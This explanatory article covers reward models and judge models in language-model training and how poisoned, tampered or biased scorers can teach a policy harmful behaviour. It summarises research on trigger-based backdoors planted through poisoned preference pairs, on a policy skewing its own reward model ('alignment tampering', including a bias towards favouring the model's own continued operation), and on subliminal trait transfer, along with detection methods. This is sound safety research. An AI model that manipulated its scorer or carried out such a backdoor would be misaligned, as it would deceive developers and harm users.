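# Compromised reward models and judge models: how they over-reward harmful outputs, and how ensembles and audits respond

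## How reward models and judge models steer training

A reward model is a program, usually itself a language model, that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score. When developers use it to train another language model, that model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model being trained so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers use reward models because collecting human ratings is slow and expensive. The training run in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), for instance, generated 64 responses to each question from a set of about 144,000 questions, so a single pass through the set would require about nine million scores.

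The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Its grader may be a reward model in the narrow sense, trained on examples of which responses people or other AI systems preferred, or a judge model, a general language model instructed (and sometimes further trained) to grade. "Scorer" refers to either one. The target quality is what the developers want the score to measure, such as correctness or harmlessness, and they rarely observe it directly.

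Some scorers make mistakes because they are weak, and others because someone deliberately tampered with their data, weights or instructions. In either case, the policy learns from the scores, so a scorer that rates harmful or worthless text highly can teach the policy to produce it.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to build a reward model. A language model already trained on good demonstrations writes two responses to the same prompt, and a labeller marks the better one. The prompt, the responses and the mark form a preference pair. Developers collect comparisons because people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an expert answer.

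A pair contains no numbers, so something has to turn choices into scores. The standard device is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each response has a hidden score r and that the chance of a labeller preferring A to B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88%, five points 99.3%. The reward model starts as a copy of a language model with one extra layer on top, which outputs a single number, and training adjusts it to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. For each pair it minimises

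loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function that the first formula writes out. A pair on which the model gives equal scores costs 0.69. If the preferred response leads by two points the cost falls to 0.13, and if it trails by two points the cost is 2.13.

The loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding 100 to the score of every response to a given prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy under the training objective, as Rafailov and colleagues prove. A score of 3 therefore means nothing by itself. The loss also contains no standard of acceptability, so two bad answers make a usable pair, and the less bad one earns the higher score.

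The labels are also noisy. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, put typical agreement among human annotators at 60% to 75%. Their experiments used a larger reward model in place of human annotators, and the smaller reward models trained on its preferences predicted 60% to 75% of validation pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

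### Judge models

A judge model can be used without training it on preference data. The developer gives a capable language model the prompt, the response and some instructions, and asks for a verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the main formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, which later papers call pointwise, it scores one answer, often from 1 to 10. Either format can include a reference solution for the judge to compare against.

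Giving a judge model a reference solution can make it much less likely to accept wrong answers. On ten mathematics questions, each judged in both answer orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials with the default instructions and in 3 of 20 with a reference solution. One of the questions it misjudged was an elementary problem that it could solve when asked separately, but the wrong answers it was shown misled it. Judges have improved a great deal since 2023, but the example shows that a model that can solve a problem may still misgrade someone else's solution. On open-ended questions, the same judge agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

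The choice between pairwise and pointwise grading depends partly on compute. Comparing eight responses in pairs takes 28 comparisons, and the number grows with the square of the group size. Pointwise grading takes only eight calls, but Zheng and colleagues warn that it may miss small differences and that absolute marks are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. Reinforcement learning also needs a number for each response, which pairwise verdicts don't directly provide. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) describes voting and tournament schemes that turn them into a ranking, while *IRPM* (2026) instead uses preference pairs to train a model that grades responses one at a time.

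Pointwise grades used as rewards can also fail to distinguish responses of similar quality. *RRC* (2026) trained a pointwise grader on HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, and used the probability it assigned to the favourable label as the score. Most of these probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so responses of similar quality often received nearly the same score. To address this, *RRC* builds the reward from rankings.

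### Choosing the best of n

The simplest way to use a score is best-of-n sampling, which works without changing the policy's weights. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the scorer grades them all, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. This becomes a training method when developers fine-tune a model on the highest-scoring responses, as Meta did with Llama 2.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probability with which the procedure returns any given response. For the response that the scorer rates highest of all, it comes to

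1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is the policy's ordinary probability of writing it. This is simply the chance that the response turns up at least once among the n samples. Suppose the scorer's favourite is a harmful reply which the policy writes once in a thousand attempts. Best-of-16 returns it 1.6% of the time, best-of-100 9.5%, and best-of-1,000 63%.

This calculation uses only the order of the scores, so the size of the scorer's error doesn't matter as long as it puts a harmful reply first. A harmful reply that scores a hundredth of a point above all the others is selected as often as one that scores ten points above them.

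Researchers use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far selection has moved the system from its starting point. It is the average, over responses from the new distribution, of the logarithm of each response's new probability divided by its old one. Beirami and colleagues show that for best-of-n, the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which many papers quote as the exact divergence, is an upper bound and sometimes a loose one. If a model has only two possible outputs, equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. Claims about how much "optimisation pressure" a given n applies usually rest on this formula. Coste and colleagues, for example, describe their largest setting, 12,500 samples per prompt, as roughly 8.4 units of KL.

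### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning changes the weights of the policy itself. In the form that became standard for chat models, the algorithm (usually proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, which makes many small updates) maximises

average score − β × KL(policy, starting model)

The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The reward model learned from responses similar to the starting model's. Rafailov and colleagues explain the penalty as a way to keep the policy where the reward model's scores are still accurate and to preserve variety in its responses.

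Without the penalty the mathematics is brutal. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the policy with the highest average score puts all its probability on the single top-scoring response, or on several if they tie. That would be so even with a perfect scorer. With the penalty, the best policy has a simple closed form:

trained probability = starting probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

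where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities for the prompt add up to one. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. On that reading a faulty scorer supplies false evidence, and β sets how heavily the evidence weighs.

Suppose the harmful reply again starts with a probability of 0.1%, β is 0.5, and the scorer rates that reply five points above all the others, which score equally. Training then multiplies the reply's odds by the exponential of 5/0.5, or about 22,000. The odds rise from 1:999 to about 22:1, which is a probability of about 96%. The penalty subtracts about 3.2 points from the policy's objective, but the higher average score adds about 4.8, so the policy still gains by shifting to the harmful reply.

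If the lead is only one point, the multiplier drops to about 7.4 and the reply ends near 0.7%, seven times more common than before but still rare. The reply reaches 50% at a lead of about 3.5 points. Doubling β to 1 also limits the effect of the five-point error, leaving the reply at 13%, but the stronger penalty holds back every genuine improvement as well. The size of the scorer's error therefore matters a great deal here, unlike in best-of-n.

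The closed form gives the policy at the optimum, but real training may stop well short of it. The scorer can reward a reply only after the policy writes it, and a reply with a probability of 0.1% takes about a thousand attempts on average to appear. Korbak and colleagues similarly distinguish failures in which the reward specifies the wrong target from failures in which training doesn't reach the target. The second kind can hide the first, because a model trained against a badly wrong scorer may look harmless only because the run was short.

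### Group-relative training

Much recent work on reasoning models uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. PPO needs a second network, about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect on each prompt. GRPO replaces that network with a comparison inside a group. The policy writes K responses to one prompt, the scorer grades them, and the algorithm computes for each response an advantage:

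advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes every token of the response more likely and a negative one makes every token less likely, with larger advantages in either direction producing stronger updates. Clipping limits how much the training objective can gain from moving the policy further from the one that generated the samples.

The arithmetic is clearest when the scorer only accepts or rejects, giving 1 or 0. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyses this case and observes that the 1 or 0 may come from matching a known answer, from running code, or from a judge model where no reference answer exists. If the scorer accepts k responses out of K, each accepted response has the advantage

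sqrt((K − 1)(K − k) / (Kk))

For groups of eight this gives the following values.

| Accepted, of 8 | Advantage of each accepted response | Advantage of each rejected response | Total upward push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 | 2.47 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 | 3.74 |
| 6 | 0.54 | −1.62 | 3.24 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −2.47 | 2.47 |

(Some papers divide by K where this formula uses K − 1 in the standard deviation, which raises the figures for one and six acceptances slightly, to 2.65 and 0.58.)

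A lone accepted response is thus reinforced more than four times as strongly as one that shares its group with five other accepted responses. This is sensible when the scorer is accurate, since a rare success on a hard problem is worth learning from, but with a faulty scorer GRPO reinforces a wrongly accepted response most strongly where correct ones are scarce. The gap also appears in less extreme cases. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model against several judges on mathematics problems. In the first ten steps, the more error-prone judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems and 61% to 67% of responses to easy ones. Accepted responses had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on the hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on the easy ones.

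The total push on a prompt, shown in the last column of the table, peaks when the scorer accepts half of the group. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) and *Goldilocks RL* (2026) both derive that this push is proportional to sqrt(p(1 − p)), where p is the share accepted. A single wrong acceptance therefore has a strong effect on one response but a modest one on the whole run, so it has to recur to change the policy much. When the scorer accepts all or none of a group, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. The training recipe in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) filters such groups out.

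Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify small differences between graded scores. If seven responses score 0.98 and the eighth scores 0.99, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.47, the same as if the seven had scored 0 and the eighth 1. When a judge's scores bunch together, a meaningless difference in the second decimal place can therefore influence training as strongly as a large one.

The original GRPO kept a KL penalty in the loss, with a coefficient of 0.04 in the *DeepSeekMath* run. Several later recipes drop it. *AgentMath* (2025) and *Reasoning Curriculum* do so to encourage exploration, and Lyu and colleagues also trained without it. Those runs still use clipping, but it constrains changes relative to the recent policy that generated the samples, so many small updates can still move the model far from its starting point.

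Even with the penalty, Mroueh proves that repeated rounds of GRPO settle at a higher probability of success than the starting model's. "Success" here means a reward of 1, so a wrong answer that the scorer accepts counts as a success. His formula has the same shape as the KL-penalised optimum. Ignoring a small smoothing constant, the odds of success after each round equal the starting odds times exp(1 / (β × sqrt(p(1 − p)))), where p is the previous round's success rate. Since sqrt(p(1 − p)) is never more than one half, the one-point difference between acceptance and rejection has the effect of a difference of at least two points, and far more when acceptances are rare.

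### The gap between score and target quality

None of these formulas contains the target quality. Best-of-n ranks responses by score, the KL-penalised objective averages scores, and GRPO standardises them. If one writes the score of a response as its target quality plus an error, the KL-penalised optimum becomes

trained probability ∝ starting probability × exp(quality / β) × exp(error / β)

and five points of error lift a worthless reply precisely as far as five points of merit lift a good one.

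Over-rewarding means scoring a response higher than its target quality warrants. It can turn a response that the policy gives one time in a thousand into one it gives nearly every time. Under-scoring the same response by the same amount can at worst remove something the policy rarely wrote. But under-scoring can do as much damage if it lowers the scores of most good responses together. Training depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt, so taking five points from every safe response has the same effect as adding five to the harmful one.

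Some gap between the scores and what the builders want is unavoidable, even when everyone is honest and careful. A reward model is always a proxy for what its builders care about, as Korbak and colleagues put it, and the choice of labellers, their instructions and their pay all shape what it learns. Labellers also disagree with each other, so for many prompts there is probably no single correct score to learn. The policy changes during training too, so the scorer has to rate responses unlike those it learned from. For that reason, *DeepSeekMath* also tried retraining the reward model on the policy's newer outputs during the run.

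According to Coste and colleagues, optimising against a fixed reward model almost always raises the score it gives, while quality by the true standard improves at first and then often declines. This decline is called overoptimisation. A developer who watches only the score would miss it, because the score keeps rising.

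## Tampered, biased and weak scorers: telling them apart

Training amplifies a scorer's errors in the same way whether they are accidental or deliberate. Deliberate errors can be harder to find, because whoever plants one can make it appear only on inputs that ordinary tests don't cover. The cases differ in whether someone intended the error and whether it appears on ordinary inputs or only under some condition.

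A tampered, or compromised, scorer is one whose data, weights or instructions someone altered on purpose. A weak scorer has errors that nobody planted. It is also biased if those errors lean consistently one way, for example towards long answers. A trigger is any feature of the input that activates a planted error, such as a word, a topic or a format.

Neither answer settles the other, so four combinations are possible:

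| | On ordinary inputs | Only under a condition |
|---|---|---|
| Someone intended it | A labeller with a stake in a company favours its products in every comparison | A reward model rates harmful replies highly when the prompt contains a trigger |
| Nobody intended it | A judge model accepts wrong proofs that sound confident | A reward model misgrades answers in a language that was rare in its training data |

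Testing a scorer cannot show whether someone intended its errors, because a tampered scorer can make the same errors as a biased or weak one. To show tampering, an investigator usually needs evidence from outside the model, such as who labelled the data, where the weights came from and who edited the instructions.

### Where tampering can enter

Annotators can tamper with the data most easily, since their job is to mark the better of two responses and they can mark the worse one instead. Developers also collect data from users who rate a chatbot's answers and strangers who upload datasets, so an outsider can contribute bad comparisons without access to the developer's systems.

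Downloaded weights are a third route for tampering. Many teams take a finished reward model from a public repository, or build their own on top of a language model that someone else trained. They can test the download on inputs they think of, but they can't tell from the weights everything its publisher trained it to do.

Someone can also tamper with a judge model through its written instructions, where a single sentence can change every grade without a training run. An insider with access to the training systems could use any of these routes, and might also be able to alter the tests that would expose the change.

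### Why the origin of an error changes the search for it

Suppose a weak judge has a false-positive rate of 5%, so it accepts one bad answer in twenty. A test with 400 bad answers will turn up about 20 mistakes, enough for a developer to see that there is a problem and roughly what kind.

Suppose a planted error appears on one prompt in 10,000. A random test of 3,000 prompts has a 74% chance of containing no such prompt. If it does contain one, the measured accuracy falls by about 0.03 percentage points, far less than the sampling error of about half a point for a scorer with 90% accuracy. And if the trigger is something nobody would write by chance, testing on more ordinary text will not expose it. Researchers have produced reward models of this kind by poisoning preference data, as described in the next section.

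Someone who plants an error can also design it with the developer's tests in mind. Nobody designs an accidental error that way, so a larger and more varied test set is a reasonable way to look for one. These differences are only tendencies, because accidental errors can be rare and appear only under certain conditions, and planted ones can be crude. Three lines of research from 2026 are harder to classify.

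### Values inherited from the base model

Two reward models trained on the same preference data can still end up with different values. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading open-weight reward models, some built on Meta's Llama models and the others on Google's Gemma. They had the reward models score possible one-word answers to 54 variations of questions such as what the greatest, or the worst, thing ever is. Then they compared the ranks of words that psychologists had already sorted into "agency" words about individual achievement, such as "success", and "communion" words about relationships, such as "love".

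On the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the negative questions, as expected if the models differ in values and not just vocabulary. The differences were medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). The ten highest-scoring words included, on average, five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based models.

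These public models differ in many ways besides their base, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two models narrowed only during about the first third of training. On a second dataset, it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to bring them close together. That figure may not carry over to other models or values. Reward models built on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, still differed from both of the others after 100,000 pairs. Two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs also kept a large gap, although their training method deliberately preserves some of the base model's abilities and may have preserved its leanings too.

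It seems clear that the difference comes from the underlying Llama and Gemma language models, because the same split appears in the probabilities they assign to words before any preference training, and even before the companies tuned them to follow instructions. It is less certain how much the difference matters for ordinary answers, because most of the evidence concerns single words. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in somewhat longer responses.

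"Biased" describes these reward models better than "compromised", because nobody planted the difference and it appears on plain questions without any trigger. Even "biased" is imperfect, since "love" is no more correct than "freedom" as the greatest thing ever. The developers got a leaning that they did not choose and that their preference data did not contain. If an accidental leaning in the base model can survive 77,000 comparisons, one planted deliberately might too, so even a developer who collects every preference label in-house depends on whoever trained the base model. Christian and colleagues did not test whether a planted leaning would survive.

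### Bias that enters through the policy's own answers

Developers often build preference data from answers written by the model they are about to train. This gives that model, the policy, some influence over its own scorer, even if every annotator is honest. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) show how in *Alignment Tampering*. If the policy's biased answers are also its better-written ones, annotators will prefer them for their quality. The label records only which answer won, not why, so the reward model learns to reward the bias as well.

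To test this, they fine-tuned a small Qwen model on prompts that contained a certain common phrase. The model learned to answer about half of these prompts helpfully while repeatedly mentioning the word "AI", and to give the rest poor, often harmful answers without the word. In place of the annotators, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst of the four became a preference pair.

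In 41.2% of the pairs, only the winner contained the word "AI", and in 0.12% only the loser did. Twenty human annotators who repeated the task on about 1,000 prompts produced nearly the same imbalance, 36.1% against 1.3%. GPT-4.1 did not favor the word itself, since it chose the answer without "AI" 79.4% of the time when two answers had similar content. But the reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings did favor the word, giving the version with "AI" the higher score in 76.9% of new pairs with similar content.

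Reinforcement learning with PPO then raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to essentially 100%. The KL coefficient was only 0.001, so the penalty barely constrained the policy, but best-of-16 selection alone also raised the share from 20% to 60%. The same procedure amplified nine other biases under best-of-n, including sexist claims, promotion of particular brands and statements in favour of the model's own continued operation.

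The size of the quality gap matters. In the main experiment it was very large, because Hahm and colleagues had the unbiased answers written to be unhelpful and harmful. When they made the biased answers only slightly better, best-of-16 still tripled the share, from 11% to 33%, but with no difference in quality the share did not rise. The share also rose, from 45% to 97%, for a policy that linked quality and bias on all prompts, so the special phrase was unnecessary.

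Two further experiments test how much the scorer and the policy each contribute to the bias. In one, Hahm and colleagues used the skewed preference data to train reward models for two other policies, whose answers showed no link between quality and bias. The share of answers with the word rose from 10% to 21% for one policy and from 11% to 15% for the other, so the scorer can pass on the bias by itself, though much more weakly. In the other experiment, they replaced the scorer with four public reward models that give lower scores to answers with the word when the content is otherwise similar. Best-of-n still made the word more common, because the answers containing it were better.

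#### Detecting it

Hahm and colleagues propose a method to detect this two-sided behaviour. For each prompt, the tester samples 512 answers, scores them, and records the model's internal representation of each. Using half of the answers, the tester applies a standard statistical procedure to find the direction in which the representations of high-scoring and low-scoring answers differ most. The tester then checks whether the representations of the other half form two separate clusters along that direction.

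The method clearly distinguished the two models, flagging 50 of 200 prompts for the manipulated policy and two for a comparison model. It was much less reliable at picking out the affected prompts. Only 44% of the flagged prompts contained the phrase that switched the behaviour on, and the method found 56% of the prompts that did. The paper gives a "false positive rate" of 56%, which appears to be the share of flagged prompts that were false alarms. The usual definition is the share of unaffected prompts that were flagged, which the figures imply was about 17%. Some false alarms probably arose because ordinary good and bad answers can also form clumps. The trigger was still the most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts, so the method could give an investigator a useful lead.

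#### Trying to prevent it

Mitigation was less successful. One approach is to retrain the reward model repeatedly on answers from the newly trained policy. Over five rounds, this eventually slowed the spread of the word, because by then nearly all of the policy's new answers contained it. The winner and the loser of a new pair usually both had the word, so the reward model learned nothing about it from such pairs. But the policy's answers also improved more slowly in the fifth round.

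Three methods for making reward models more robust faced the same trade-off between raising the policy's win rate and keeping the word out of its answers. With WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, the policy's answers beat the original policy's in more than 90% of comparisons, but every answer contained the word. InfoRM, which tries to discard information irrelevant to preferences, held the share of answers containing the word to 59%, but the win rate reached only 64%. RRM, which adds artificial pairs to break up accidental associations, held the share to 67%, with a win rate of only 70%. Hahm and colleagues conclude that mitigation remains an open problem, and they don't settle whether the effect arises in ordinary training without anyone setting it up.

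In this case, the reward model trained on the skewed data is compromised, because someone built the policy so that its answers would skew the comparisons. The tampering reached the reward model through the collected data, but each label was a fair judgement, so an audit of the annotators would have found nothing wrong. If the link between quality and bias had arisen by accident, the same reward model would be merely biased. The four public reward models were not compromised, because nobody had altered them. They correctly scored better answers higher, but didn't penalise the bias enough to outweigh the difference in quality.

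### A preference that passes through labels or scores

In the experiments on alignment tampering, a reader could at least see the bias in the training data. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. The original experiments trained one model on text written by another. More recently, researchers have studied whether a judge can pass on a trait even if the student (the policy under training) never sees anything the judge writes.

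#### Labels

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, used two copies of the same seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, one as the student and one as the judge. The student wrote several continuations of a list of numbers. The researchers told the judge that it loved a particular animal and measured how much this raised the probability it assigned to each continuation, compared with neutral instructions. The continuation with the largest increase became the preferred response, and the one with the smallest became the rejected one. They then trained the student on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model, and asked it to choose its favourite animal from a list of five.

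They also trained a second student with the labels reversed. If the labels carry the judge's preference, the first student should give the judge's animal a higher probability than the second does. This happened on 96% of the questions for lions, 82% for cats and 52% for pandas, the last being about what chance would give. A second round of training strengthened the effect when the students imitated the preferred continuations, but weakened it for all three animals under DPO.

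This labelling procedure is unusual. Developers don't normally compare a judge's probabilities with those of a neutral version of the same judge, and doing so isolates the preference. When Magistrali and colleagues tried a more realistic judge, which named the response it preferred, the effect mostly disappeared or reversed. When the preference for the animal was only in the judge's instructions, the first student came out ahead on 0% of the questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. With a judge also fine-tuned to favour the animal, the figures were 2% for cats, 84% for lions and 62% for pandas. The researchers did not test judges built on a different model from the student's.

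#### Scores

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) removed the neutral twin and did test other models. The students, a Llama with about one billion parameters and a Qwen with 1.7 billion, wrote lists of numbers or invented words. A judge scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text, and GRPO trained the student on those scores in groups of eight. The judge was a copy of the student's starting model, instructed or fine-tuned to favour one animal. Each run was paired with another that had the same starting weights and prompts but a judge that favoured a different animal, so that comparing the two runs would cancel out whatever their judges had in common.

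Of 46 valid combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals, 18 showed a statistically reliable shift towards the judge's animal. Six of the 18 involved only numbers. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7% between partner runs, and by about 18% at most. Kim and Choi sampled actual answers in twelve combinations. The student's choice of animal changed in two of these, but neither result was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

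A judge's animal influences the student through small biases in the scores. Judges of invented words favoured strings that shared letters with their animal's name, and judges of numbers favoured larger or smaller ones depending on the animal. These biases are a tiny part of the score, but they can change which lists in a group rank highest. Replacing the scores with ranks made no detectable difference in the two combinations tested. When both partners instead received the average of the two judges' scores, the transfer disappeared, though the students moved about as far from their starting points as before.

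Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge was built on a different model from the student. None of the 46 combinations that paired a Llama student with a Qwen judge, or a Qwen student with a Llama judge, reached their threshold. Neither did any of the 16 trials with eight-billion-parameter judges, including judges from the student's own family. The preference still showed in these judges' scores, but it raised the scores of different lists, which did not push the student towards the animal.

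Kim and Choi are right to caution that an effect they did not detect may still exist, because their matched comparisons used eight pairs of runs per combination, while each of the 18 positive results rests on at least 16. The pooled results from all 46 combinations are better evidence, and they show clearly stronger transfer from a judge built on the student's own model than from one built on the other family. Sharing a model was not sufficient, since in three combinations judges that had learned the same preference from differently constructed examples did not reproduce the effect.

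A further twelve combinations tested traits less harmless than a liking for otters. The judge's instructions favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, while the student still wrote only invented words or numbers. Six combinations showed a reliable shift at the end of training, four towards the judge's trait and two away from it. Where the student's implied choices about its own manner shifted towards the judge's trait, they did so by at most one percentage point.

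#### Whether such a judge is compromised

The judges in both studies were compromised because the researchers deliberately gave them preferences, through instructions or weights. A judge that acquired the same preferences in pretraining would be biased instead, but its scores could look identical. Neither study provides much evidence about the judges most developers use, which write out a grade or verdict. The strong results come from judges that score text by its probability, and the one test in which judges stated their choices produced weak, inconsistent results.

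These judges also show that accuracy tests on ordinary inputs can miss a bias. Their preference slightly affects the score of every list of numbers and needs no trigger, but no list is a wrong answer that the judge could be caught accepting. Kim and Choi suggest checking a judge before training by giving it a named trait and then its opposite, and measuring whether the difference in scores would push the particular student being trained towards the trait. In the twelve combinations with rude, harsh or persuasive judges, the check identified the three that never showed transfer and predicted the initial direction of the other nine. It did not predict that two of those nine would later reverse, and it can only test for traits that someone has thought to name.

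## Why a tampered scorer passes ordinary tests

A scorer with a planted error can grade ordinary responses as well as an honest one does. It ranks safe replies above harmful ones until the trigger appears, and then it reverses the order. With r for the score, the attacker wants two inequalities to hold:

without the trigger: r(prompt, safe reply) > r(prompt, harmful reply)

with the trigger: r(prompt + trigger, harmful reply) > r(prompt + trigger, safe reply)

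A tampered scorer ranks replies normally when the trigger is absent, so ordinary tests don't reveal the tampering. When the trigger is present, it ranks harmful replies above harmless ones, and training on those scores pushes the policy toward harmful replies. The scorer has to reverse the order of replies to the same prompt, because adding five points to every reply would leave their order unchanged and teach the policy nothing.

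Developers usually test a reward model by counting how often it gives the higher score to the response that people preferred. On data without the trigger, this count is the clean accuracy, and the second inequality has no effect on it. Suppose a reward model is right on 73% of clean pairs and 40% of triggered ones, and one test pair in 10,000 happens to contain the trigger. Its measured accuracy is

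0.9999 × 73% + 0.0001 × 40% = 72.9967%

or about 0.003 percentage points below the clean figure. For a fall that small to reach twice the test's sampling error, the developer would need more than 700 million pairs. Even a trigger in one pair out of a hundred would lower the result by only a third of a point.

Reading the individual mistakes would hardly help either. Even without tampering, a reward model with 73% accuracy gets almost 600 of 2,200 pairs wrong, mostly because people disagree about which response is better, so one more wrong pair wouldn't stand out.

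### Corrupting the reward model

Much of the later work builds on an experiment by Rando and Tramèr (2023) in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. They considered an attacker who, as an annotator, writes harmful prompts, adds a trigger, and marks the more harmful of two replies as the better one. To simulate this, they altered a random share of the roughly 42,500 harmlessness comparisons in a public Anthropic dataset. They then trained 7- and 13-billion-parameter reward models based on Meta's Llama 2 and tested each on about 2,200 pairs with and without the trigger.

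| Share of pairs poisoned | 7B, clean | 7B, triggered | 13B, clean | 13B, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The introduction gives a fall from 75% to 44% at the lowest rate, and the main text gives "approximately 40%". Both loosely summarize the same results.

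Poisoning barely changed accuracy on clean inputs. The poisoned 7B models scored about one percentage point higher than the unpoisoned one, a difference small enough to be chance. On inputs with the trigger, accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing. At the higher poisoning rates, it came close to 26%, which is what a model with 74% accuracy would score if it reversed every choice.

The 212 poisoned pairs could outweigh more than 42,000 honest ones because only the poisoned pairs contain the trigger, so every training example with the trigger supports the attacker's preference. The model can fit both sets of pairs at the same time, and doing so lowers its training loss. Rando and Tramèr got similar results with six other triggers, which suggests that a developer can't rule out the attack by screening for one particular kind of text.

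### Getting the error into the policy

A corrupted reward model does not always produce a corrupted policy. When Rando and Tramèr trained policies with PPO against the 7B reward models, the planted behaviour appeared clearly only when they poisoned about 5% of the pairs, ten times the share that was enough to corrupt the reward model. At that rate, the policies gave harmful replies to triggered prompts, even on topics absent from the training data, while the average harmlessness of their other replies stayed the same. Rando and Tramèr measured this by having an unpoisoned reward model score replies to 224 test prompts, with the trigger removed from the prompt before scoring.

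The gap probably has several causes. A reward model learns from finished pairs, so each poisoned example includes a harmful reply and a label favouring it. The policy gets no labels and must write a harmful reply to a triggered prompt before the scorer can reward it, which a model with safety training seldom does. It also has few chances to do so at low poisoning rates. Rando and Tramèr used the same prompts for both stages, so at a rate of 0.5% only one training prompt in 200 carried the trigger, compared with one in 20 at 5%.

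The reward is also less consistent at low poisoning rates. With 0.5% poisoning, the reward model still ranked the safe reply higher in more than four out of ten triggered pairs, so the policy gets mixed signals. Another test suggests that the reward's consistency matters more than the number of triggered prompts the policy sees. With 3% poisoning, one pass of PPO failed to plant the behaviour. Two passes succeeded, but the effect was weaker than after one pass at 5%, even though the policy had seen more triggered prompts in total.

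The result depends heavily on the shared prompts. If a developer draws the reinforcement learning prompts from a separate, trusted source, the trigger may never appear during the policy's training, and the second inequality would then have no effect.

#### Later evidence on the 5% figure

Rando and Tramèr also left the poisoned examples in the data for supervised fine-tuning, the stage before reinforcement learning in which the model imitates example answers. They did this for simplicity and state that the attack works without poisoning this stage. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) give reason to doubt that claim. They poisoned the two stages separately and together, using Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion.

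Poisoning only the fine-tuning stage worked at first. Altering 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) made the models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests containing the trigger, but training with PPO against a clean reward model then brought compliance close to zero. Poisoning only the reward model, by reversing 5% of its preference pairs, also left compliance close to zero. When Sanderson and colleagues poisoned both, the behaviour returned strongly in the larger models. The fine-tuning data had taught the policy to write harmful replies after the trigger, and the corrupted reward model then rewarded them.

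The paper's evidence that a poisoned reward model is harmless by itself is thinner than its summary implies. The main results for that case are labelled as coming from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen, which the paper elsewhere describes as entirely resistant to the attack. The 8-billion-parameter Llama provides some support. When 3% of the reward model's pairs were poisoned and the fine-tuning data contained a different trigger, the reward model's trigger had an almost negligible effect on Llama. These models are also newer than Llama 2 and were trained on different fine-tuning data, so the experiment isn't a strict replication.

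Still, the 5% threshold seems specific to one setup. A developer might poison a copy of the reward model's data as a test, see no change in the policy, and conclude that the pipeline is safe. That conclusion could be badly wrong if someone has also tampered with an earlier stage.

DPO makes the attack easier by removing the reinforcement learning stage. With DPO, Sanderson and colleagues needed to reverse only 2% of the preference pairs to get full compliance from the smallest Qwen, without changing the fine-tuning data. This fits the explanation that PPO protects the policy by requiring it to find the harmful reply on its own.

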